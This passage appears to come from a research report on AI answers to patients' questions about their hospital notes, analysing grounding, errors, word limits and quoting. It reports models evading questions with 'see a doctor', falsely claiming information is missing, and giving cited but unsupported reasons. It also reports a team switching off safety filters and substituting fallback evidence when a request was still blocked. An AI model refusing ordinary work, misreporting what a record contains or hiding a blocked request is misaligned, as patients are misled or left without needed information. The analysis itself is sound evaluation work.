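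The system's answer seems more responsive because it gives a reason. It begins with the claim that doctors recommended ERCP because medication alone "may not effectively clear the biliary obstruction". That may well be right as general medicine, but the answer presents it as the doctors' own reason and cites sentence 1, which confirms only that there was an obstruction.

The answer ends with the claim, cited to sentence 3, that medication "such as IV Zosyn" was not enough to flush out the sludge and stones. Zosyn is an antibiotic. Doctors give it for infection and would not expect it to clear stones. A patient who had asked about Udiliv could easily conclude that doctors had tried a drug on the sludge and it had failed. Checking the citation might not help, because sentence 3 does mention Zosyn.

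Strict grounding would remove both claims. It would not by itself produce a good answer, as the clinician's version shows. A safe answer has to admit the gap, for example:

> These notes contain no reason for choosing ERCP over medication and no mention of Udiliv. According to the notes, stones and sludge were blocking the bile duct, and pus was draining from it. Doctors placed a stent to drain the duct. When the stent blocked, they removed it along with several stones. Your doctor can explain whether medication could have worked in your case.

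The words "these notes" matter. The excerpt is part of one document, and the doctors' reasoning may be elsewhere in the record.

ArchEHR-QA gives systems little reason to write this way. Its creators kept only notes that could answer the question, so gaps like this one arise mainly where the clinician's question differs from the patient's. Human raters judged whether each answer addressed the question by choosing "yes", "partially" or "no". These labels don't distinguish an honest statement that the notes lack the answer from an evasive reply.

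### When the record is wrong, out of date or inconsistent

If the notes contain an error, an answer drawn only from them repeats it and adds a citation that makes it look reliable. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence here on how often patients notice errors. Their paper, *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, analysed a 2017 survey at three US health systems. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one of their outpatient notes, 21.1% had at some point found what they thought was a mistake. Of those, 42.3% called it serious, or about one in eleven of all the note readers surveyed.

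The researchers classified 356 of the mistakes that patients called very serious. Diagnoses accounted for 27.5%, medical history for 23.9%, and medications or allergies for 14.0%. Another 6.5% were notes that patients said belonged to someone else. One note recorded lung cancer in a patient who had never had it. Another patient found an infusion dose wrong by a factor of ten.

Nobody checked these reports against the facts, and only 21.7% of the patients invited took part. People who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. But patients cannot spot every error, and someone who was unconscious in intensive care can check little of a discharge summary. Patients in fair or poor health were nearly twice as likely as healthier ones to report a serious mistake, which is a concern for a tool meant for people just out of hospital.

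A safe answer says where its information comes from, as in "The discharge summary lists...", so that the patient can object. If the patient's message conflicts with the note, the answer should point out the conflict and direct the patient to the care team, because a model cannot tell which is right. It could also explain how to request a correction. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a survey in which only about half of the patients and families who noticed a serious mistake reported it. One barrier was the lack of a clear way to report mistakes.

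A note can also mislead even when every sentence in it is correct. In the bile-duct excerpt, doctors place a stent in sentence 1, remove no stones in sentence 2, and remove the stent and several stones in sentence 7. An answer drawn only from sentences 1 and 2 would have a source for every statement, but it would lead the patient to believe that the stent and stones were still there. The system's answer mentions "stenting" but not the stent's removal.

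Documents in the same record can also disagree. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, one patient's pathology summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes, but the detailed report listed three. The difference changed the cancer's stage and the treatment options, and the physician had read only the summary. A system given only that summary would repeat the lower number. If it has both documents, it should report both numbers and flag the difference. Ren found a similar problem with guidelines, where contradictory passages accounted for 16 of the answers marked as unfaithful.

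In the bile-duct case, the clinician's question refers to the patient as "him", while the note uses "her". The mismatch probably comes from pairing a forum post with a stranger's record. In a working portal, it could mean that the note belongs to another patient, and a system should check before it answers. ArchEHR-QA is a poor test of whether systems would do this, because its creators edited the forum posts to match the notes.

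### When the answer needs general medical knowledge

Almost any answer written for a patient needs some outside knowledge. The bile-duct excerpt uses the abbreviation ERCP throughout, so the clinician went beyond the note by spelling it out in the answer. Recognising Zosyn as an antibiotic also goes beyond the note.

A case from Soni and Demner-Fushman shows how far clinicians go beyond the notes. A 59-year-old man had a burst bulge in the body's main artery (a ruptured aortic aneurysm), and his child asked why surgeons had operated. The note records the rupture and the emergency repair, but not why a rupture calls for surgery. The reference answer explains that without immediate repair "the patient will die". This is probably the most useful sentence in the answer, although it has no citation.

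Another uncited claim, that aneurysm repair cannot be put on hold, is too broad, because doctors often just monitor a small aneurysm that has not ruptured. The weakest claim, though cited, is that the surgery was "absolutely necessary" because the man's heart stopped twice during the operation. The note confirms the two cardiac arrests, but they do not show that the operation was needed. The system's answer makes a similar mistake by giving the arrests as a reason for the operation.

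Soni and Demner-Fushman acknowledge next to the example that some sentences in the reference answers may be unsupported. Systems that follow the notes-only rule therefore produce answers that are somewhat less similar to reference answers that break it.

Human raters also usually accepted outside knowledge when they noticed it. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's study of 2,800 answers, they marked general knowledge as acceptable in 27.3% of ratings and as incorrect or conflicting in 3.8%, so they judged it wrong about one time in eight. These proportions are rough because raters often disagreed on the labels.

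The scoring also rewarded acceptable outside knowledge. On the general knowledge criterion, an answer gained a point for using it, scored zero for using no outside knowledge, and lost a point for conflicting knowledge. A system that followed the notes-only rule perfectly would rank below one that regularly broke it by adding acceptable outside knowledge.

In the aneurysm case, an answer drawn strictly from the notes would mention only the rupture and the emergency repair. A safer answer would add a sentence such as "In general, a ruptured aorta is fatal without emergency surgery." The words "in general" mark this as a fact about ruptures rather than something recorded in this man's note.

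### When a model wrongly reports that something is missing

Llama 4's answer that there was no order for taking the tuberculosis tablets is a false statement of absence, because it overlooked the schedule for reducing the dexamethasone. The answer is defensible if "order" means only which tablet comes first, since the schedule sets the dose over time. But a wife who reads that there is no order will probably conclude that there are no instructions to follow. Her husband might then stop the steroid abruptly, which can be dangerous after prolonged use because the body may not be making enough of its own.

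The notes-only rule does little to prevent a model from wrongly reporting that information is missing, and may encourage it. A model told not to guess can easily comply by saying the notes don't contain the answer. Citations offer little protection, because a reader can check a positive statement against one sentence but has to read the whole note to check that something is absent. In the antibiotics case, the system that claimed there was no information cited the heading "Discharge Instructions".

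Evidence selection can also cause the same mistake. If a system writes only from selected sentences, it can find no schedule in them and wrongly report that the notes have none. The best selectors of 2026 still missed about a third of the essential sentences, so this could happen often unless the system checks the full text first.

A safe answer to the wife would give the dexamethasone schedule as written. If the note has no order for the other tablets, the answer could say so about those tablets alone. Before saying that any medicine information is missing, a system could list every medication instruction in the full note and compare that list with its draft. It should also name the document it searched, because a nurse can quickly check a claim like "the discharge summary does not mention this."

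### Declining to answer

Sometimes a model produces no answer at all. Arvan and colleagues saw this happen in two ways with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's Azure service. In 11 cases a content filter returned nothing, and trying again usually worked. In eight others, all involving sensitive clinical content, the model itself refused, and asking it to correct its output did not help. Generating several draft answers helped somewhat, because one draft could succeed even if another was refused.

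Hosen and colleagues switched off the adjustable safety filters in Google's interface to stop them blocking legitimate clinical terms. That is reasonable for hospital notes, which are full of drugs, injuries and descriptions of the body. If a request is still blocked, their system uses the note's first three sentences as evidence. This is harder to justify because it hides the failure. A patient would be safer with a plain message that the system could not answer and that a member of staff will answer instead.

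More often, a model avoids the question. Ren tested Gemma 4 E4B on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya and found that it replied with something like "see a doctor" 32.7% of the time. A new prompt that required concrete guidance before any referral cut this to 3.2%. The answers then included 27.9% of the key facts experts had listed, up from 13.9%, but potentially harmful answers also rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

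The test with correct passages showed a similar tradeoff. Among the flagged answers, the new prompt reduced refusals from 27 to 7 but increased unsupported additions from 28 to 55. Contradictions fell slightly, from 51 to 44.

This trade-off may be weaker in larger models. When the prompt also set out the steps of a consultation, Qwen3.5-397B's answers included 55.3% of the key facts in the Kenyan cases, up from 29.5%, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell from 8.3% to 4.2%. These results come from advice to nurses, for whom "see a doctor" is often useless. When a patient asks why a doctor chose one treatment over another, referring them back to that doctor may be the right answer, as long as the reply first gives what the notes contain.

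A system also has to recognise when to decline. One simple method is to decline when no passage is similar enough to the question, but Ren found no workable threshold. A loose threshold kept 90% of the fully relevant guideline passages, but only 26% of what it kept was fully relevant. A strict threshold raised that share to 41% but lost three-quarters of the relevant passages. Similarity would probably work no better for clinical notes, since it is poorly suited to "why" questions.

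### Strict grounding or added explanation

The main argument for answering only from the notes is that patients can check the answers. Someone with the note can compare it with the answer line by line, but most patients can't tell sound medical knowledge from a fluent mistake. The pneumonia patient's family, for example, could not have known that antibiotics "as a precaution" was a guess. General knowledge that is true of most patients can also be wrong for a particular patient.

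The rule's drawback is that a list of recorded facts often fails to answer the question. Patients ask why something happened, but notes are written for other clinicians and leave out what every clinician knows. If the answer leaves it out too, patients have to work out the connection themselves or ask a general chatbot that has never seen the record. Clinicians evidently find the strict rule hard to keep to, since their own reference answers break it.

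Separating general medical statements from claims about the patient's care resolves much of the disagreement. "A ruptured aorta is fatal without surgery" explains a recorded event, and anyone can check it in a textbook. "Doctors recommended ERCP because medication might not work" is a claim about what particular doctors thought, and only the record or the doctors can confirm it. A sensible rule would allow general statements if the answer labels them as general, and would require the notes to support every claim about the patient. General statements would still need checking, because they can be wrong or fail to apply to the patient.

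One way to make them easier to check is to give the model approved explanations along with the record. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) tested something close to this. They generated 500 artificial menstrual-health records, of the kind a tracking app might hold, and had GPT-4o (2024), Qwen2.5-14B (2024) and Phi-4-mini (2025) summarise each one for the user. Each model was given a basic prompt, a prompt that required it to stay within the data and preserve uncertainty, and that second prompt plus plain-language definitions from an existing collection.

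| Average across the three models | Basic prompt | With constraints | Constraints and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | 24.2% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Uncertain findings stated as definite | 29.7% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Important data left out | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.4% |

In the last column, a claim counts as supported if it follows from either the record or the definitions. Overconfident claims, such as "your cycle is irregular" where the data justify only "may be irregular", became less common in all three models, but the models still stated about a quarter of uncertain findings as definite.

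With constraints and definitions, GPT-4o left out 13.0% of the important data, down from 21.9%, but Phi-4-mini left out 28.6%, up slightly from 26.4%. The constraints alone made the summaries sound somewhat more alarming, and adding the definitions reversed most or all of that. Ayadi and colleagues scored this tone without considering whether alarm was justified, so the change could be good or bad for safety. The constrained summaries were also harder to read.

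Software produced all these scores, and no clinician checked them. The records were tidy data fields, which are much easier for a model to stick to than a discharge summary, and the models were much less capable than current ones. The most useful result for patients' questions is that adding the definitions did not noticeably increase unsupported claims in any model, and reduced them in GPT-4o from 18.6% to 15.2%. This suggests a system can explain medical terms without making more claims that the record doesn't support, as long as the explanations come from a source someone can check.

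## What a word limit does to an answer

A system that selects the right sentences and adds nothing to them can still leave out something the patient needs when it fits the answer into 75 words. How much it leaves out depends on how much the notes contain and how the system shortens long answers.

### Where the limit comes from

In the 2025 rules, the organisers of ArchEHR-QA base the 75-word limit on earlier research into what users prefer and on their own baseline experiments, which the rules do not describe. In the published paper on the dataset, Soni and Demner-Fushman cite only the earlier research, which consists of two studies from 2003 and 2006. Neither study tested a 75-word answer or involved patients asking about their own care.

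In *What Makes a Good Answer?*, Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003) asked 32 students with strong computing backgrounds to look up facts, such as who first reached the South Pole. The answers came from an encyclopedia and were always correct. Students saw either the fact alone or the fact with the sentence, paragraph or whole document it came from, and they liked the paragraph best.

In that study, however, the paragraph was the source text around the answer, and the students used it to confirm the fact and to answer related questions. The finding supports showing patients the passage in the note that an answer came from at least as much as it supports a 75-word limit.

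*A Framework to Predict the Quality of Answers with Non-Textual Features* (Jeon, Croft and colleagues, 2006) studied Naver, a South Korean site where members of the public answer each other's questions. Annotators rated 894 answers as bad, medium or good. The chance that an answer was good rose with its length up to a point, then fell. But bad answers on such sites include jokes and insults, which tend to be short. The pattern therefore partly reflects the difference between jokes and real replies, and is weak evidence of how long an answer to a patient should be.

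The word limit probably suits clinicians better than patients, because medical terms save words and the limit applies before anyone translates the answer into lay language. Changing "thoracentesis" to "doctors drained fluid from around her lung with a needle" turns one word into ten, so a translated answer may well exceed the limit.

Still, some limit is better than none. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India edited answers a language model wrote for cataract patients. They found most of the answers accurate but needlessly long, with several paragraphs where one or two sentences would do, and they worried that the length would confuse patients. That was the doctors' judgement, not a test of what patients understood.

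### The word budget

The dataset's averages give a rough idea of how tight the word limit is. The average excerpt has 381.2 words in 25.7 sentences, or about 15 words per sentence, and 6.6 of those sentences are essential. If the essential sentences are of average length, copying them all would take about 98 words.

| Notes | Words per sentence | Essential sentences | Words needed to copy them | Cut needed to reach 75 |
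|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 14.9 | 7.0 | 104 | 28% |
| Emergency department | 14.5 | 5.2 | 76 | 1% |
| All | 14.8 | 6.6 | 98 | 23% |

In the average emergency case, a system could copy out nearly every essential sentence, but in intensive care it has to compress or drop more than a quarter of the words. The reference answers are almost the same length in both settings, at about 73 and 72 words, so patients with more complicated stays don't get longer answers.

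Essential sentences are probably longer than average, which would make the limit tighter than the table suggests. Excerpts include headings such as "Brief Hospital Course", which count as sentences and lower the average. The four essential sentences in the bile-duct case average 28 words (113 in total), and the two in the aneurysm case average 24 (48 in total). Both averages are well above the estimate, but two cases are too few to correct it.

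Repetition in the notes makes the limit easier to meet. Under the guidelines, sentences that contain the same critical information are all essential, and a writer can merge them without losing anything. In the aneurysm case, for example, both essential sentences record the emergency repair. But in the bile-duct case, the clinician cut 113 words to 78, still three over the limit, mostly by leaving out a temporary stent in the pancreas, the day of the second procedure and a blood-clotting result.

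The averages also cover excerpts of widely varying length, from 76 to 1,028 words. They exclude most of the 2026 test cases, whose excerpts average 34 sentences. If a quarter of those sentences are essential, as in the older cases, copying them would take about 130 words.

### Answers that don't need 75 words

An answer can omit a fact even when the word limit leaves room for it. Llama 4's answer about the woman with cirrhosis omitted the drainage and her follow-up, but it had only 49 words. The clinician's 11-word sentence about the follow-up would have fitted. The clinician's answer covers the drainage, both drugs, the follow-up and the monitoring in exactly 75 words.

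The same thing happened in the case about recovery after bowel surgery. Llama 4 used 60 words, ten of them on the patient's diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. It left out that she would stay on antibiotics after discharge, that her wounds were still healing and that she had to learn to manage a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Soni and Demner-Fushman print nine answers to the aneurysm question from Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Mixtral, ranging from 24 to 57 words. A higher limit probably wouldn't have helped these models much, because their answers didn't reach the existing one.

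A fixed length can also cause harm when the notes contain too little to fill it. Clinicians had to write about 75 words for every case, and no reference answer is shorter than 55 words. The antibiotics case has only two essential sentences, but its reference answer is 64 words long. It mentions the lung infection three times and ends with the inference that the antibiotics were necessary.

The reference answer in the aneurysm case has exactly 75 words. The two sentences based on the essential part of the note use 24 of those words. Another 36 words make the answer's two weakest claims, that aneurysm repair cannot wait and that the cardiac arrests show the operation was necessary. Nobody can tell whether the clinician added these claims to reach the word count. Arvan and colleagues set a similar length requirement for a model, asking it for 70 to 75 words.

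### How systems keep to the limit

The simplest way to limit an answer's length is to state the limit in the prompt. Yurt and colleagues asked for at most 75 words, or about five sentences. The model then leaves out content without showing what it omitted, and it may still exceed the limit. Remaki and colleagues, who competed in 2025 as the team LIMICS, found that only two of their prompting methods consistently stayed within the limit. Answers from the others had to be shortened in a separate step.

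Their best method was a chain of prompts with compression built in:

1. o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, reads the patient's message and the note and writes a detailed answer of any length.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, also from 2025, picks the smallest set of note sentences that directly supports this answer.
3. The same model rewrites the answer from those sentences alone and cites them.
4. It compresses the answer to 75 words and keeps the same citations.
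5. If the answer is still too long, the model tries up to three more times under stricter wording. If that fails, the whole chain starts again with a new random seed.

Facts can disappear at any step after the first, and in the last two steps, keeping the citations can hide the loss. Suppose the full answer to the antibiotics question explains that low oxygen led to an x-ray, which pointed to pneumonia, and cites sentence 5. The compressed version might mention only the pneumonia and still cite sentence 5. Both versions would get the same citation score. Soni and Demner-Fushman noticed a related fault in Llama 4's answers, which sometimes cited a relevant sentence without conveying its content accurately.

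On the development cases, the chain averaged a citation F1 of 59.3%, compared with 56.6% for a single prompt to GPT-4.1-mini. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the chain also used a second model and selected evidence separately.

Restarting also discards an answer that was hard to shorten and keeps the first one that fits, which may contain fewer facts.

The table gives the share of outputs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that met every requirement after each attempt in Arvan and colleagues' correction loop.

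| Attempt | Development cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Final | 100% | 100% |

The test column covers 470 outputs from ten experiments on the same 47 cases. Length caused 168 of the 177 errors on the first attempt (94.9%). Since 168 outputs failed, it seems that all of them were too long. Arvan and colleagues attribute the lower rate on the test cases to longer notes and unfamiliar kinds of question.

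More than a quarter of the test outputs needed at least three versions. A correction that names only the word count gives the model no guidance on which facts to keep, so it could meet the limit by removing a repeated phrase or a follow-up appointment, and either would count as a success. The 100% figure therefore measures compliance with the word limit, with no matching count of the facts lost in each rewrite. The LIMICS results also lack this count.

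Such a count would not be hard to make, because the correction loop already gives the model its rejected answer. Researchers could save each version, list the facts that are in the first but missing from the last, and ask a clinician which of them mattered.

After the competition, Arvan and colleagues tried moving the length limit into a separate model call. The model wrote an answer without a limit, reworded it in a clinical style and then shortened it. On the 20 development cases, the average score for similarity to the reference answers rose from 32.2 to 34.1. The answers were also somewhat easier to read and about the same length as before. Separating the tasks seems to help with style, but the system took 9.5 times as long. These measures also do not count lost facts.

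Hosen and colleagues use a script to cut long answers to 75 words. The script then finds the last full stop in the remaining text. If ending there keeps at least 45 words (60% of the limit), the answer ends there. Otherwise, the script keeps all 75 words and adds a full stop, even mid-sentence.

Truncation cuts words from the end of an answer regardless of their meaning, and writers often put follow-up and warnings there. The clinician's answer about cirrhosis, for instance, ends with the liver specialists and the monitoring of the patient's weight and urine. Cutting mid-sentence can be worse, because the added full stop makes a fragment look complete. "She can stop the steroid only after her doctor has lowered the dose" could become "She can stop the steroid." A script that doesn't distinguish full stops from decimal points could also end an answer partway through a dose of 1.5 mg.

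### Length, false statements and missing facts

The clearest way to test the effect of a word limit would be to give one model the same questions and notes, vary only the requested length, and count false statements and missing facts separately. The ArchEHR-QA competitions don't allow this comparison because every entry had the same limit. Other evidence is less direct, and the findings are mixed.

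Counting errors per answer favours short answers. If one statement in 20 is false regardless of the answer's length, and errors are independent, an answer with four statements has a 19% chance of containing at least one false statement, and an answer with twelve has a 46% chance. Each statement in the short answer is just as likely to be false, and the answer may omit eight things that the patient needed to know.

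Longer answers can also include more unsupported advice. In Ren's test, asking for more guidance roughly doubled the unsupported additions flagged in Gemma 4's answers, although that prompt changed more than length. The doctors in *Editing with AI* found a similar problem with generic fasting advice that suits general anaesthesia but not local anaesthesia. A one-sentence answer has less room for such advice.

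An instruction to be brief can make a model less accurate. When Giskard, a French company that tests AI models, added this instruction in its 2025 Phare benchmark, most models became less resistant to hallucination, with drops of up to 20%. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false claim takes more words than going along with it. The benchmark used general questions without clinical notes, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the size of the effect may differ when current models answer from a patient's notes.

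The explanation does apply to patients' messages. If the family in the antibiotics case had written that doctors gave the drugs for the head injury, a good answer would have to correct this before giving the real reason. ArchEHR-QA rarely tests such corrections, because its annotators rejected notes that contradicted the question. Its 75-word limit may therefore seem more adequate there than it would on a patient portal.

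Caveats also take up space. A safe answer to the bile-duct question uses about 15 words to admit the gap in the notes and about 12 to refer the patient to the doctor, which together is more than a third of the limit. These statements are easily lost when an answer is shortened, because no sentence in the notes supports them.

Caveats seem to be rare in answers of this length. In Arvan and colleagues' 20 development cases, clinicians used about one hedging expression for every two answers, and the model used slightly fewer. Without longer answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether the word limit is responsible.

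A short answer can also pick up errors if a later step rewrites it. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), researchers had several models edit physicians' replies to make them more empathetic. When the original reply was under 200 characters, or roughly 35 words, the edited version had on average 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. When the original was over 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the models treated short replies as incomplete and filled them in.

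The models differed in how much of the added material was sound. Mistral's precision, which reflects how many of the facts had support, was 88% with long replies and 65% with short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision stayed between 90% and 95% at every length. The study compared replies that happened to be short or long, rather than varying the length requested from the model, so the replies may have differed in other ways.

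This matters for ArchEHR-QA because answers are later translated into plain language. Soni and colleagues also report that eight of the 24 teams in 2025 reworded their answers. If a system checks only the 75-word draft, any errors introduced by rewriting it reach the patient.

### Alternatives to a fixed limit

The word limit could vary with the number of essential sentences in each case. A 75-word limit gives the average emergency case about 14 words per essential sentence, and the same rate would give the average intensive-care case a limit of about 100 words. A working system would not have the experts' labels, so it would have to base the limit on the number of sentences it selected itself. If it selected too many, its answer would be too long, so the limit would need a maximum.

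The word limit could also depend on how many questions the patient asks. The wife who asked about her husband's tablets and his fever could then get a reply to both, even if the reply about the fever only advised her to call the care team.

Another option is to reserve words for warnings, corrections and gaps in the notes. A system might allow 75 words for the answer and 25 more for these. A program can check the two parts separately, so a model could not drop a follow-up appointment to make room for a detail of the surgery. The model should leave the extra words unused when it has nothing to put there. Otherwise, models would probably fill them with "see a doctor", and patients would learn to skip them.

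A short answer could also expand when the patient selects it, showing more explanation or the note sentences that support each statement. This is closer to what students preferred in the study by Lin and colleagues. When they had several related questions, students who could see the whole source document asked fewer than half as many questions as those who saw only the fact, and took no longer overall.

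Patients may never expand a short answer to read the rest. In one study, students asked for less surrounding text when researchers labelled a source as trusted, and they accepted nearly 98% of the answers from those sources. Patients would probably trust their own hospital's portal similarly, so anything they need to act on has to be in the part they see first.

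## Quoting, paraphrasing and summarising

Systems reword sentences from the notes because answers must fit into 75 words and notes rarely answer a patient's question directly. Rewording can change a sentence's meaning even when the system has chosen the right sentence and cited it correctly. Quoting the sentence avoids this problem but has other problems.

### What each method keeps

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, define the three methods strictly. A quotation must not misrepresent the context of the words it repeats. A paraphrase must contain exactly the same information as its source, so that each implies the other. A summary can leave out information and skip steps of reasoning, so the source implies the summary but not the reverse.

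Because of this one-way relation, checking whether the note supports each sentence of an answer will catch additions but not omissions. If the note records that a patient had pneumonia and improved on antibiotics, the answer "She had pneumonia" passes this check even though it leaves out the treatment and her improvement.

The last column of the table shows how many words each method needs for the two essential sentences in the ruptured aortic aneurysm case.

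| Method | What it keeps | Main risks | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The exact wording, including numbers, doubts and negations | Jargon, irrelevant detail, sentences that mislead out of context | 48 |
| Paraphrase | All the information | A new word that changes the meaning | Nearly as many, minus any repetition |
| Summary | The main point | Lost details, false links between facts | As few as 7: "Surgeons operated because his aorta had ruptured" |

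Real answers usually mix the methods. Much of what ArchEHR-QA teams call paraphrase is summary by this definition, because it leaves something out.

### The aneurysm case in four versions

The man's child asked why surgeons had operated. Sentence 1 of the note records his transfer for emergency repair of the ruptured aneurysm. Sentence 2 describes the operation, in which surgeons used a tube made of Dacron, a polyester fabric. Sentence 3, which the annotators labelled supplementary, mentions two cardiac arrests during surgery. Sentence 8, which they labelled not relevant, describes the wound as it healed.

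Soni and Demner-Fushman print the clinician's answer and Llama 4's paraphrase. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) give the quoted version and its compressed form in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*.

| Version | Words | Sentences cited | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's answer | 75 | 1, 2, 3 | Treats the cardiac arrests as proof that surgery was necessary |
| Llama 4's paraphrase | 57 | 1, 2, 3 | Gives the cardiac arrests as a reason for the surgery |
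| Quoted version | 80 | 1, 2, 8 | Lists the healing wound as a reason for the surgery |
| Compressed version | 36 | 1, 2, 8 | Never directly explains why surgeons operated |

Llama 4's answer correctly begins with the rupture, but it ends with the statement that surgeons operated "to save the patient's life after he experienced cardiac arrest twice during the operation". It correctly cites sentence 3 for the arrests, which did happen during the operation. The order of events is wrong, since surgeons cannot have decided to operate because of something that happened after they started. The family might conclude that his heart had stopped before surgery and repeat this to his next doctor.

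Soni and Demner-Fushman print nine model answers to this question, and two of them, both by Llama 4, contain the same reversal. Three others add a reason that is not in the note, such as preventing "further bleeding and potential death". Those are the three that models wrote before choosing their citations. Models may add more when they don't have to cite as they write, but one case is too little to establish this. The remaining four answers are faithful and mention only the rupture and details of the operation.

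The quoted version contains a mistake much like Llama 4's. It opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" then lists three sentences from the note. The third reports that the surgical wound is healing well apart from a small open area. Each quoted sentence is accurate, but the opening words present a result of the operation as one of its causes.

Even the quotation differs slightly from the note. The note describes the open area as "@1cm around and 1/2cm deep", while the quoted version has "~1 cm around and 0.5 cm deep". The measurements are the same, and someone may have tidied the example for print, but a program that pasted the original sentence would not have changed it.

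The compressed version removes the false reason along with the text about the wound, but leaves "See also:" and a citation to sentence 8. It also loses the opening words, so it describes a transfer and an operation without directly answering the question. It has 39 words to spare, enough to explain that surgeons operated because the aorta had ruptured.

Quoting a phrase would have worked better than quoting whole sentences. "The operation was an 'emergent repair of his ruptured thoracoabdominal aortic aneurysm'" is 12 words long, gives the reason for the operation and leaves out the wound. Worledge and colleagues built their quoted answers similarly, with quotations that averaged 14.5 words and made up 82% of the text.

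### How the KR Labs template works

Kovács and colleagues, who competed in 2025 as KR Labs, wanted to keep the model from rewriting the facts. Their system has four steps:

1. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2025, flags the relevant note sentences. In an alternative version, a smaller classifier does this.
2. Gemma writes a template for the question, such as an opening phrase followed by gaps.
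3. The system inserts the flagged sentences into the gaps word for word, with their numbers.
4. If the answer is longer than 75 words, Gemma summarises it and keeps all the citations.

The last step undoes much of the design. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit often forced a summary, so the answers were not consistently verbatim. They also warn that the model can introduce subtle errors when it writes the template, and recommend checking templates for accuracy. The check would have to cover the finished answer, because the problem with "due to" appears only when the wound sentence follows it.

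Quotation also depends heavily on good selection, because a template prints a badly chosen sentence in full. On the preliminary labels, only 48.1% of the sentences that the KR Labs system cited were essential and 50.7% were either essential or supplementary, so about half were irrelevant.

The system's overall score was 42.0, compared with 30.7 for the official baseline. Quotation may have contributed little to this difference, because the system also had much higher recall of the essential sentences (56.8% against 21.9%).

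### Paraphrase and summary in other systems

Remaki and colleagues, the LIMICS team, designed a pipeline that only paraphrases. A small text-classification model picks the relevant sentences, and a language model rewords them into an answer without seeing the rest of the note. This keeps out irrelevant parts of the note only if the classifier selects well. One of the team's best classifiers found 90% of the essential sentences, but only 36% of the sentences it picked were essential, so even a faithful paraphrase of them would consist mostly of nonessential material.

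Remaki and colleagues concluded that their chain of prompts, which ends by compressing the answer, worked better than the paraphrase pipeline. But for the paraphrase pipeline they report scores only for selecting sentences, not for the answers, so the result is little evidence of whether paraphrasing is safer than summarising.

To shorten answers from the team's other methods, a script grouped neighbouring sentences with the same citations and asked GPT-4.1-mini to summarise each group. If that failed, the script inserted the sentence "Additional supporting evidence." with the leftover citations. Like "See also:" in the aneurysm answer, this points the patient to part of the note without explaining what is in it.

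Other teams summarised from the start, and some lost relevant facts as a result. Ghinea and Rîncu (2025), in *UNIBUC-SD at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used Gemma 3 27B to summarise the selected sentences. To meet the word limit, the model typically dropped one relevant passage for every three to five irrelevant ones. When asked to shorten answers of 80 words or more, it often cut them to 40 or 50 words, well below the limit.

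*WisPerMed at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Büns, Damm and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used DistilBART-Med-Summary, a small model trained to summarise medical text. The system cut each answer off at 75 tokens. A token is often only part of a word, especially in medical terms, so this limit was stricter than the rules required.

Majeedi and colleagues tried to remove errors by comparing several answers. GPT-4.1 wrote five candidates from the selected sentences, and a second prompt merged them, keeping only claims that the candidates consistently supported. This should remove an error that appears in only one candidate, but it could also remove a useful fact that only one included. It will not help when a model repeats its mistake, as Llama 4 did in two of its three answers about the aneurysm.

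Irankhah and Fodeh tested a two-step method in which a model wrote a draft with citations, then rewrote it using only the cited sentences. The second step can remove unsupported claims, but it can also introduce new wording errors. Irankhah and Fodeh found that errors arose when a model combined several note sentences into one loosely supported paraphrase, though they did not count how often this happened.

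### Which comparisons are controlled

The competition rankings cannot show which method of rewording is safest, because teams also used different models and selected different sentences. A few researchers compared methods more directly.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues: quotation, paraphrase, summary and freer writing | Source passages and model | Freer answers were more useful but harder to check |
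| Soni and Demner-Fushman: copied sentences or model-written answers | Test cases and, apparently, the method of filtering sentences | Similarity to clinicians' answers was 30.3 for copying and 30.0 to 33.0 for the models |
| Irankhah and Fodeh: one-step writing or a cited draft and rewrite | Development cases, number of examples and, apparently, models | Similarity was 28.3 for one step and 33.5 for two |
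| Ghinea and Rîncu: summary of all sentences or only selected ones | Summary prompt | Overall score was 45.6 for all sentences and 48.1 for selected ones |
| Remaki and colleagues: paraphrase pipeline or chain of prompts | Development cases | The chain selected sentences better, but the paraphrased answers have no score |

Worledge and colleagues came closest to testing paraphrase directly against summary. They had GPT-4 write a quoted answer to each question, then revise that answer into a paraphrase, a more concise version and a freer version with added information. People then rated the answers and checked their citations. The questions included requests for medical advice.

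From extracts to free writing, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. These figures do not show the separate effect of moving from paraphrase to summary. Part of the fall in citation quality could come from how the researchers added citations. They matched quotations to the source automatically but used GPT-4 to find support for reworded sentences.

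The sources were mostly web pages, which are easier to read than clinical notes, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But quotations will probably still be easier to check, because people only have to confirm that the words are in the source and not taken out of context. With a paraphrase or summary, they also have to judge whether the new wording means the same thing.

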